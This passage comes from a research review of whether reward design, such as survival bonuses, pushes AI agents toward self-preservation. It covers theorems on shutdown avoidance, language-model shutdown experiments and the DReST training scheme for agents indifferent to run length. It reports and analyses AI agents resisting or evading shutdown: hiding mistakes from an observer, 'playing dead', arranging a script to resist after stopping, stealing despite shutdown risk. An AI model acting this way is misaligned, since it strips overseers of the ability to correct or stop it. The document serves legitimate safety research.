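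Other designers now limit the bonus for using tools from the start. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), the bonus for search effort is capped, and it is zero unless the answer earns some credit. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), the agent can collect a given bonus only once per episode, whether or not it completes the task, so repeating a call earns nothing more.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) raises the concern that an agent could run the same test command several times to satisfy a judge that looks for repeated attempts at a fix. It therefore adds a reward of −1 for such repetition and 0 otherwise. Like clipping, this term can never by itself reward an extra step. *SearchArt* (2026) instead bases a reward on the length of the whole run. This reward rises with the number of turns at first, stays flat for a while, and then falls under a growing penalty for looping.

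Turn rewards can also do harm for reasons unrelated to the number of turns. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found that badly designed turn rewards lowered performance on customer-service tasks by up to 14 percentage points. They attribute this to rewards that didn't properly separate good runs from bad ones, which led to updates in the wrong direction.

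Not every wasted call comes from a reward for calling. In *CARE-PO* (2026), 82.8 per cent of 221 runs by two models contained a call that the agent could have dropped or merged with an adjacent one, and the agent could have removed 68 per cent of all calls without losing the evidence for the answer. These figures measure redundancy but don't show whether training caused it.

### When longer reasoning helps

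More steps are useful when they bring in new information, correct a mistake or break a hard problem into parts. Fatemi and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of dead ends, points from which a model is unlikely to recover, such as endless repetition. Writing more gives the model further chances to find the answer when the risk of reaching a dead end is low, but makes failure more likely when that risk is high.

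They also report that correct answers are usually shorter than incorrect ones. For one small reasoning model, correct answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems averaged 3,518 tokens and incorrect ones 11,519. This doesn't show that shorter reasoning is more accurate, because difficulty confounds the comparison. Hard problems call for longer solutions and also produce more errors. A fairer test would compare long and short attempts at the same problem.

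Search agents offer a more direct way to tell useful steps from padding. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search for the information it adds. The trained agent averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on questions that need several, while an agent rewarded on the whole run averaged 2.0 and 2.3. On single-fact questions, the first search had an information gain of 1.18 and the second only 0.24. On questions that need several facts, the first three searches gained 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31, so a second search was much more useful there.

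## Whether a survival bonus leads to self-preservation

A search agent that makes needless calls, or a mathematics model that pads its solutions, has learned to prolong its episodes. A system can have this habit without a general disposition to avoid shutdown. The habit is also distinct from a reward that favors longer episodes, since a system can be trained on such a reward without learning to prolong its episodes.

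The robot arm that hovers beside its block has both a reward that favors longer episodes and a habit of prolonging them. Nothing suggests that it has a disposition toward self-preservation, which would require it to act to keep itself running in situations it never met in training, and to resist endings other than reaching the block. Its inputs are the positions of the blocks and the gripper, so it couldn't detect an engineer about to unplug it. A reward can also favor longer episodes without producing even the habit. TAMER agents received mostly praise but had no incentive to prolong episodes, because they chose actions based only on the next rating.

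A survival bonus gives an agent a direct reason to keep running, because each further step earns reward. The reason is instrumental if further steps earn nothing but the agent has to keep running to reach something that does. Unlike a direct reason, an instrumental one can disappear when the task is done. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from a goal worth 1, earns nothing else, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Switching it off now lowers its return by about 0.83, but switching it off after it reaches the goal doesn't lower it at all. If the robot instead earns 0.02 at every step forever, switching it off at any point lowers its return from then on by 2.

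### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses how the level of reward affects whether an ideal agent seeks or avoids its own death. The agent is AIXI, a mathematical model that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI's model of the world, $\nu$, gives a probability for each percept $e$ (an observation together with a reward) that could follow an action $a$ after a history $h$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that the agent perceives nothing more and takes no more actions:

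$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.2, the agent dies with probability 0.1.

An agent that maximises expected reward provably values every policy exactly as it would if death led to an absorbing state with reward zero. The proof splits the expected return into a part from histories in which the agent is alive and a part from histories in which it has died. The first part is the same with or without the absorbing state, because histories with a living agent have the same probability in both cases. The second part adds nothing, because its rewards are zero. An agent can therefore act as if death had a value of zero, even if its program never assigns death a value. A training program that stops adding rewards at the end of an episode has the same effect.

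Suppose the agent knows its environment exactly, and one available action brings certain and immediate death. No percept can follow that action, so every term in its expected return has probability zero, and the action's value is zero. If rewards are never negative, any action with a nonzero value has a positive value, so the agent avoids death whenever such an action is available. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value, so the agent chooses death.

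An agent that dies implicitly receives zero reward from then on, so death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. For example, an agent that receives 0.6 per step while alive would receive −0.4 after the subtraction, which is worse than the zero it gets for dying. But if the designer models death as an absorbing state with its own reward of 0, and subtracts 1 from that too, the agent receives −1 per step after death and living is still better. Any offset that also applies in the absorbing state preserves this preference.

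Martin and colleagues conclude that changing the reward range adjusts the agent's drive to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using the range as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose dangers of its own.

Under the theorem about non-negative rewards, an agent that earns 1 for reaching a distant goal and nothing before it avoids death, just as an agent with a survival bonus does. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no reward left to earn, because the proof requires some action with a value above zero.

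AIXI has to learn about its environment but never experiences its own death, so each risky step it survives makes a safe world look more likely. Its estimate of the risk on the path it takes drops to zero, whatever the true risk. It can still assign a high risk to actions it always avoids, such as jumping off a cliff. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the training program continues after each episode and uses recorded falls to update the policy, but the policy can learn only from the kinds of ending that occur in training.

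### The argument in five premises

Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may not behave like their ideal ones. For a trained system, the argument from a survival bonus to self-preservation needs five premises:

1. Continuing earns more than ending.
2. The agent's actions affect when the episode ends.
3. Training maximises the sum of the rewards over steps.
4. What the agent learns carries over to situations outside the training task.
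5. The agent treats shutdown as the same kind of ending as those in training.

The first three premises are enough to produce a habit of prolonging episodes. A general disposition toward self-preservation also requires the other two. The table shows how the premises apply to four kinds of system.

| | Walking robot | Chatbot scored once per response | Model with summed step rewards | Long-running agent |
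|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing earns more | Yes | No | Yes, if scores are positive | Depends on the reward |
| Actions affect the ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training maximises a sum over steps | Yes | No, only one score | Yes | Depends on the reward |
| Learning carries over | Very little | To other prompts | To other problems | Possibly widely |
| Shutdown is the same kind of ending | No | No | No | Depends on the training |

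A walking robot such as Hopper learns to stay upright, as its task requires. Its policy receives the positions and speeds of its joints and outputs torques, so it can't detect or affect a power switch.

The argument that a survival bonus leads to self-preservation doesn't hold for a chatbot trained on single responses. Even with a length bias, the model gains nothing by never finishing, because an answer is scored only when it is complete. Ending an answer also doesn't shut the model down. The same model goes on to the next prompt, and in training it ends many thousands of answers, including its best ones. An answer's score doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the model again, so a preference for long answers gives the model no reason to keep itself running.

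Gao and colleagues trained a mathematics model with summed step rewards, and it learned to write empty steps. Its accuracy on test problems collapsed, which suggests that the habit carried over to new problems. But the model learned to delay the end of a piece of text, which is different from learning to avoid being shut down.

An agent that works for hours with software tools could satisfy all five premises. It earns more reward by continuing if every turn brings a positive reward, or if developers add up ratings from users who mostly give praise. It may be able to run commands that affect the computer it runs on. It also works through language, so a lesson from one task can apply to many others. Whether shutdown resembles the end of a training episode depends on how those episodes ended.

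In some experiments, a person could end the episode by intervening. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* describes how an agent learned to avoid being stopped when an emergency stop cut off further reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) builds this kind of intervention into the decision problem. An observer keeps a running total of penalties for the agent's conduct and may end the run, after which the agent earns zero until the episode's scheduled end. Here the last premise holds by design, and the designers intend the agent to avoid termination, because it has to infer from the terminations which conduct the observer objects to. If the agent can avoid termination only by acting more carefully, it will do that, but if it can also hide its mistakes from the observer, the same reward encourages concealment.

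The premise about generalisation is the hardest to judge. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its reward, with GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples without it. Training on reward hacking also caused some other misaligned behaviour, so teaching a language model one narrow fault can lead to others. But those examples showed a model cheating, which is a broader lesson than writing too many steps, and the experiment doesn't show that a model that learned to write extra steps would also resist shutdown.

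Developers can also make the first premise false by choosing a suitable offset, learning a reward for the absorbing state, or training the agent to be neutral about how long it runs.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

An agent may have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival bonus. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of environments most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. This is because an agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, whereas an agent that keeps running can reach many. For example, if an agent could stay in shutdown or in any of nine other states, and ten different rewards were assigned to these states at random, the best state for a patient agent would be one of the other nine in 90% of cases. Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change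 this, because the agent in this setup keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward for ever.

The goals an agent learns in training aren't a random sample of all possible rewards, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the rewards under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state where it can shut down or go on to other new states. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in these new states.

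Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutting down, which the agent receives once. Let $r_s$ be the reward of some state that the agent can keep returning to, and $V$ the expected number of visits, with later ones discounted. If shutdown is the best choice, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \ge V r_s.$$

With a high enough discount factor, $V$ is greater than 1. Now swap the two rewards. Returning to the state earns $V r_{\text{off}}$ and shutting down earns $r_s$. If rewards are positive,

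$$V r_{\text{off}} > r_{\text{off}} \ge V r_s > r_s,$$

so the agent stays on. The swap affects only states outside the training data, so the new reward fits the training just as well. With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour staying on, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown. That is half with one state and 90 per cent with nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, and the argument depends on it. Suppose $r_s = -1$, $V = 5$ and $r_{\text{off}} = -2$. Staying on then earns −5 and shutdown earns −2, so shutdown is better. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on earns −10 and shutdown earns −1, so shutdown is better by a wider margin. If all rewards are negative and every alternative to shutdown continues forever, then shutdown is better under every goal when the discount factor is close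 enough to 1.

Like a survival bonus, the result thus relies on the convention that rewards stop at shutdown and are not negative before it. This is a large assumption for learned rewards, because comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine whether the rewards are above or below zero. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that every goal consistent with training is equally likely, and that no state from training is reachable from the new state. They ask for further work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

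### Objections to the counting

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a goal's usefulness doesn't show that an agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent with several goals may accept shutdown even if staying on would be useful to it.

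He also questions whether the number of states predicts behaviour. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. This would give designers an easy substitute for shutdown if agents behaved that way. But they might not, because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, and in that case the number of states doesn't predict what agents do.

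Thorstad also argues that the existence of many alternative values doesn't show that an agent could easily have had them. There are many ways to harm an old lady, but someone who would rather help her across the street than rob her didn't avoid the opposite preference by luck. He also points out that a theorem about shutdown doesn't show that an agent would seek power over humanity. This second point matters for arguments about catastrophe, but not for the narrower question of whether a system would avoid shutdown.

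Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't wonder whether it is acceptable to take an unattended albino snake. Language models also learn general concepts such as theft, which lets them refuse unfamiliar invitations to steal. They might similarly learn that they should honour requests to shut down.

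This is a good reason to reject a uniform draw, but it doesn't show that training will teach the intended goal. The CoinRun agent also learned a general behaviour, running to the end of the level, and it ignored the coin when the coin was elsewhere. Even if training doesn't draw goals at random, a survival bonus could make it favour goals that involve staying on. The objection therefore weakens the counting argument more than the five-premise argument, which already depends on how learning generalises.

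Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers by default from what it prefers after a request. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request can also be informative, since people who urgently want a system off have probably noticed a problem. Both points could apply to a language model that has learned to weigh people's wishes, but they don't help with an agent that maximises a fixed sum of step rewards. For that agent, a request only makes it more likely that the rewards are about to stop.

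### Rewards for approaching shutdown

Reward learning can create another reason to stay on. If people choose between segments by where they lead, a program that assumes they choose by partial return will assign reward to states that are only steps towards something good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe such a learned reward $\hat r$, up to its scale and a constant, as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V^*$ of what can follow:

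$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*.$$

They show with a three-state example that even a small $\beta$ can ruin the agent's behaviour. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. Success takes it to a halfway state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with reward $M$. The goal leads back to the common state. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, always moving on earns an average of about 0.97 per step.

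Suppose the learned reward gives the halfway state +5 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Staying there earns 5 per step, compared with about 1.03 for moving on. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

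They also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. Short exercises are a step towards recovery, but a cured patient stops coming, so the highest return may come from repeating them for ever.

The same could happen with shutdown. Suppose a person wants an agent to shut down and prefers behaviour that brings shutdown closer, such as saving files and closing programs. The learned reward is then positive for these preparations. The agent can collect that reward only while it is running, so it has an incentive to keep preparing and never finish.

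Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That description seems wrong, because the agent is rewarded for the preparations and stays on in order to repeat them, much as in a positive circuit. The incentive also does not come from a survival bonus, because their model ranks policies by average reward over an endless run, and adding a constant to every reward does not change that ranking. Subtracting an offset would therefore leave the incentive in place, and a designer would have to separate rewards for progress from rewards for the outcome. The shutdown case is hypothetical, so the agent on the ladder is the closest they come to evidence for it.

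### Evidence from language models

Several groups have reported behaviour in language models that resembles self-preservation. A preference for survival could produce it, but so could persistence at a task, unclear instructions or imitation of human writing.

Thorstad discusses two experiments on shutdown. In the first, by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour. Persistence at an assigned task explains both results. The follow-up doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override, and Schlatter and colleagues' own clarifications had worked less well, especially on one model. But a strong, general drive to survive shouldn't depend so much on wording. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026)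 similarly attributes such behaviour to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions, rather than to an inner will to survive.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to judge whether one system should replace another while playing the role of one of them. Most models often favoured whichever system they were playing, at rates ranging from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. The researchers interpret this as a self-preservation bias, but a model that argues for its assigned side would give the same answers. The rate also fell when models reasoned for longer, even within the same model. Because the training was the same in those cases, a preference fixed by the training reward can't by itself explain the difference.

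*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language-model agents acted in survival-oriented ways in a simulated world, and suggests that this behaviour comes from pre-training on human text. That is plausible because people write a great deal about staying alive, and it would mean the behaviour needs no survival bonus in later training. But the behaviour alone is not enough to show which stage of training produced it, and the paper leaves open whether the agents had formed goals or were matching patterns in text.

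*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. Uuk and colleagues rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered the property's full scope and applied outside the experiment. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the property exists. The evidence was limited to narrow experimental settings, few studies, or both. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would apply in real use. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. They add that influential studies with striking results were probably over-represented.

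No study appears to have traced shutdown avoidance in a language model to any kind of survival bonus, including a length-biased reward. The tests used models trained on many sources of data and reward, so the results can't isolate the effect of one. Researchers would need to compare models that differ only in the offset of their training reward. If a survival bonus were the cause, lowering the offset should make a model more likely to stop even with work left to do, and raising it should make the model resist shutdown even when its task is finished.

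## Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

If positive rewards give an agent a reason to keep running, a designer could make them negative instead, but Martin and colleagues showed that an ideal agent whose rewards are all negative until shutdown seeks shutdown. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

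People could withhold shutdown until the agent has done something useful, but the agent might then find another way to cause its own shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) warn that it might behave badly on purpose so that people switch it off. It might also do serious harm while making sure that nobody could switch it back on. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change in the environment can create a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, which would let the agent "play dead" by entering it.

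No level of reward between these extremes works for every task either. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step on one task, 0.2 on another, and nothing after shutdown. Subtracting 0.4 from each step leaves 0.2 and −0.2, so the agent avoids shutdown on the first task and seeks it on the second. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under six conditions, an agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

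Another proposal, utility indifference, corrects the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. A history, or trajectory, is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step history to another, but it should have no preference between any ten-step history and any twenty-step one. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

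An agent can lack a preference between two histories, in this sense, without valuing them equally. Suppose it always chooses a short history with two coins over a short history with one, but chooses at random between either of these and a long history with four coins. If each history had a single value, the long history's value would have to equal the values of both short histories, but those two values differ. An ordinary reward function gives each history a single return, so adding an offset to the reward cannot produce this pattern.

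Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half the time. In the real world, he says, an action only makes some lengths more likely and others less, and a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, if a shop gives away an ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

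He applies this to an agent that cares only about making paperclips and could resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it. The proposal is meant to make agents allow shutdown even when their goals are badly wrong, as this one's is.

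The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent with fewer resources for its goal. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power. One exception is an agent whose most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button. He suggests having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

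### The DReST reward

The experiments measure two things. Let $p_l$ be the probability that the agent's history has length $l$. Let $C_l$ be the average value of the coins it collects in histories of that length, with later coins discounted, and $C_l^*$ the highest average that any policy could reach. The scores are then

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l,$$

$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_l p_l\, \frac{C_l}{C_l^*}.$$

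With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a history of the length it chose.

To train for both, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. In run $i$ of the series, a coin of value $c$ earns

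$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose. Dividing by $m$ prevents a longer run from earning a higher reward just because it offers more coins.

Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two runs, it earns 1 in the first run whichever length it picks. In the second run it earns $0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.95$ for repeating the length and $0.9^{-0.5} \approx 1.05$ for switching. The agent would do best by switching every time, but it can't remember or observe its earlier choices. If it chooses the long run with probability $p$, its expected return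 is about

$$1.949 + 0.105 \times 2p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$. Over two runs the gain is small, but over 32 runs an agent that always picks the same length earns about 15.9, while one that picks at random earns about 32.7.

The agent still has to perform well at whichever length it picks. If it took only the coin worth 2 in a long run, $c/m$ would fall to 0.5 and the agent would lose half its reward for that run. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected return has the highest possible neutrality and usefulness.

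### From one grid to unfamiliar ones

Thornley and colleagues first tested the DReST reward on very simple agents that stored their choice probabilities in a table. In the main test, a run on a small grid lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed a delay button. The best reachable coin was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the value of the coins, for 131,072 runs each. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the default agents.

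The calculation needs $m$, which designers may not know for a complicated task. In a separate test, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so designers could use a rough estimate of $m$. However, a score of 0.5 is weak neutrality, since an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time gets that score.

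These agents trained and took their test on the same grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They used PPO and another standard algorithm, A2C, and trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and reward:

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
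|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The agents' neutrality carried over imperfectly to new grids. A score of 0.75 means choosing one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time.

The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised the researchers, because the default agents had scored higher on the training grids. They suggest that choosing at random reduces overfitting, which means learning details of the training grids that don't apply elsewhere. The way usefulness is measured may also contribute, because DReST agents take the short run more often, and collecting everything available may be easier in a short run.

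### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on written versions of the coin task. They gave it 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer to reduce oversight. It chose to do so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained on the default reward. But each scenario had only two options, so a model that had learned to answer at random would have scored about the same.

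A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 2,048 prompts about ordinary work such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at each of two run lengths. The models then faced a different kind of choice, in which they could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

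In one of these prompts, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a draft that would score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down later, with a draft that would score 9. It can spend time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but either draft would then score one point less. Doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the score for both run lengths, so a neutral agent would not do it.

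| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Usefulness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Random answering can't explain these results, because it would have moved the probability of giving up reward towards 0.5. The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so the results are evidence for Thornley's prediction that an agent without preferences between lengths won't give up reward to change the odds of each length.

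The effect is partial, since the model still pays with probability 0.23 or 0.30. Always taking the more likely answer would nearly eliminate paying, but would also stop the model from choosing randomly between lengths.

Control prompts gave mixed results. Qwen favoured changing the shutdown odds when this improved the score at both lengths, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown, regardless of the consequences. That might be good for safety, but it isn't the neutrality the theory describes.

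All these tests consist of single written choices. *ShutdownMod* (2026) uses a more realistic method. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and lets the agent check whether the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. No test has yet shown that models trained with DReST stay neutral in long tasks of this kind, where they would have many chances to affect their own shutdown.

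### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. With coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. The loss grows without limit as the longer history becomes more valuable. The neutral agent's usefulness score would be 1 in both examples, because the score compares it only with the best policy for the length it chose.

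Thorstad compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay tax because, whether or not they are jailed, they will be better off with the money. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection about a driver who can pay $10 to protect a parked car. The driver should pay, because they would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A neutral agent has no such preference for a longer history, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's reasoning well, but Thorstad is objecting to its performance, and the user may well prefer the longer history.

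Neutral agents can still plan ahead. Thornley compares them to people who are certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment but would still save for the future. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Under a stronger version of his condition, the agent adds up the results for the short and long runs without weighting them by probability. Investing gives 0 + 3 and taking the dollar gives 1 + 1, so it invests. A neutral agent can also avoid accidents, because "shutdown" can mean receiving a particular signal, and a robot that waits for traffic to pass isn't changing when that signal arrives.

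But the prospect of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent from anything. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown before then from 1 to 99 per cent. Honest work brings the user $100 on average and theft brings $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts. This works better for small harms than for large ones, because people have to notice the theft and be able to withstand the damage.

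Thorstad thinks that whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Thornley's theorem about the button assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about the consequences. An agent that respected people's wishes would care about the interference itself, especially after they had asked it to stop. Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard in case training fails to produce that respect. He expects neutrality to be easier to teach because it is simple and a training program can easily measure how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other conditions generalise. Without such a comparison, we can't rule out that neutrality fails in the same unfamiliar situations as respect for people's wishes.

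### Whether such an agent is coherent

An agent with gaps in its preferences can seem open to exploitation. Suppose it holds a short history with two coins. It may swap this for a long history, since it has no preference between them. It may then swap the long history for a short one with one coin, leaving it with something it likes less than what it started with.

Thornley points out that the gaps in the agent's preferences lie between histories of different lengths, whereas every real-world option leaves some chance of each length. Under his stronger condition, the agent can rank all such options, so the gaps affect its choices even though there are none between the options it actually faces.

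A neutral agent may still be inconsistent in another way, by arranging in advance for resistance to shutdown that it would later refuse to pay for. In one example, a coin toss decides whether the agent's last step of work earns $3 or nothing, and people are likely to shut it down before that step only if the toss is favourable. The agent won't pay to resist after a favourable toss, but before the toss it may build a robot to resist on its behalf. With the robot, a long history is more likely to include the $3, so the average total for long histories rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while the total for short ones stays at $2.

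Thornley expects this to matter little in practice, because the agent must be able to commit itself in advance, and committing uses resources. But for an agent that works with software, the commitment could be a short script that runs after the agent has stopped.
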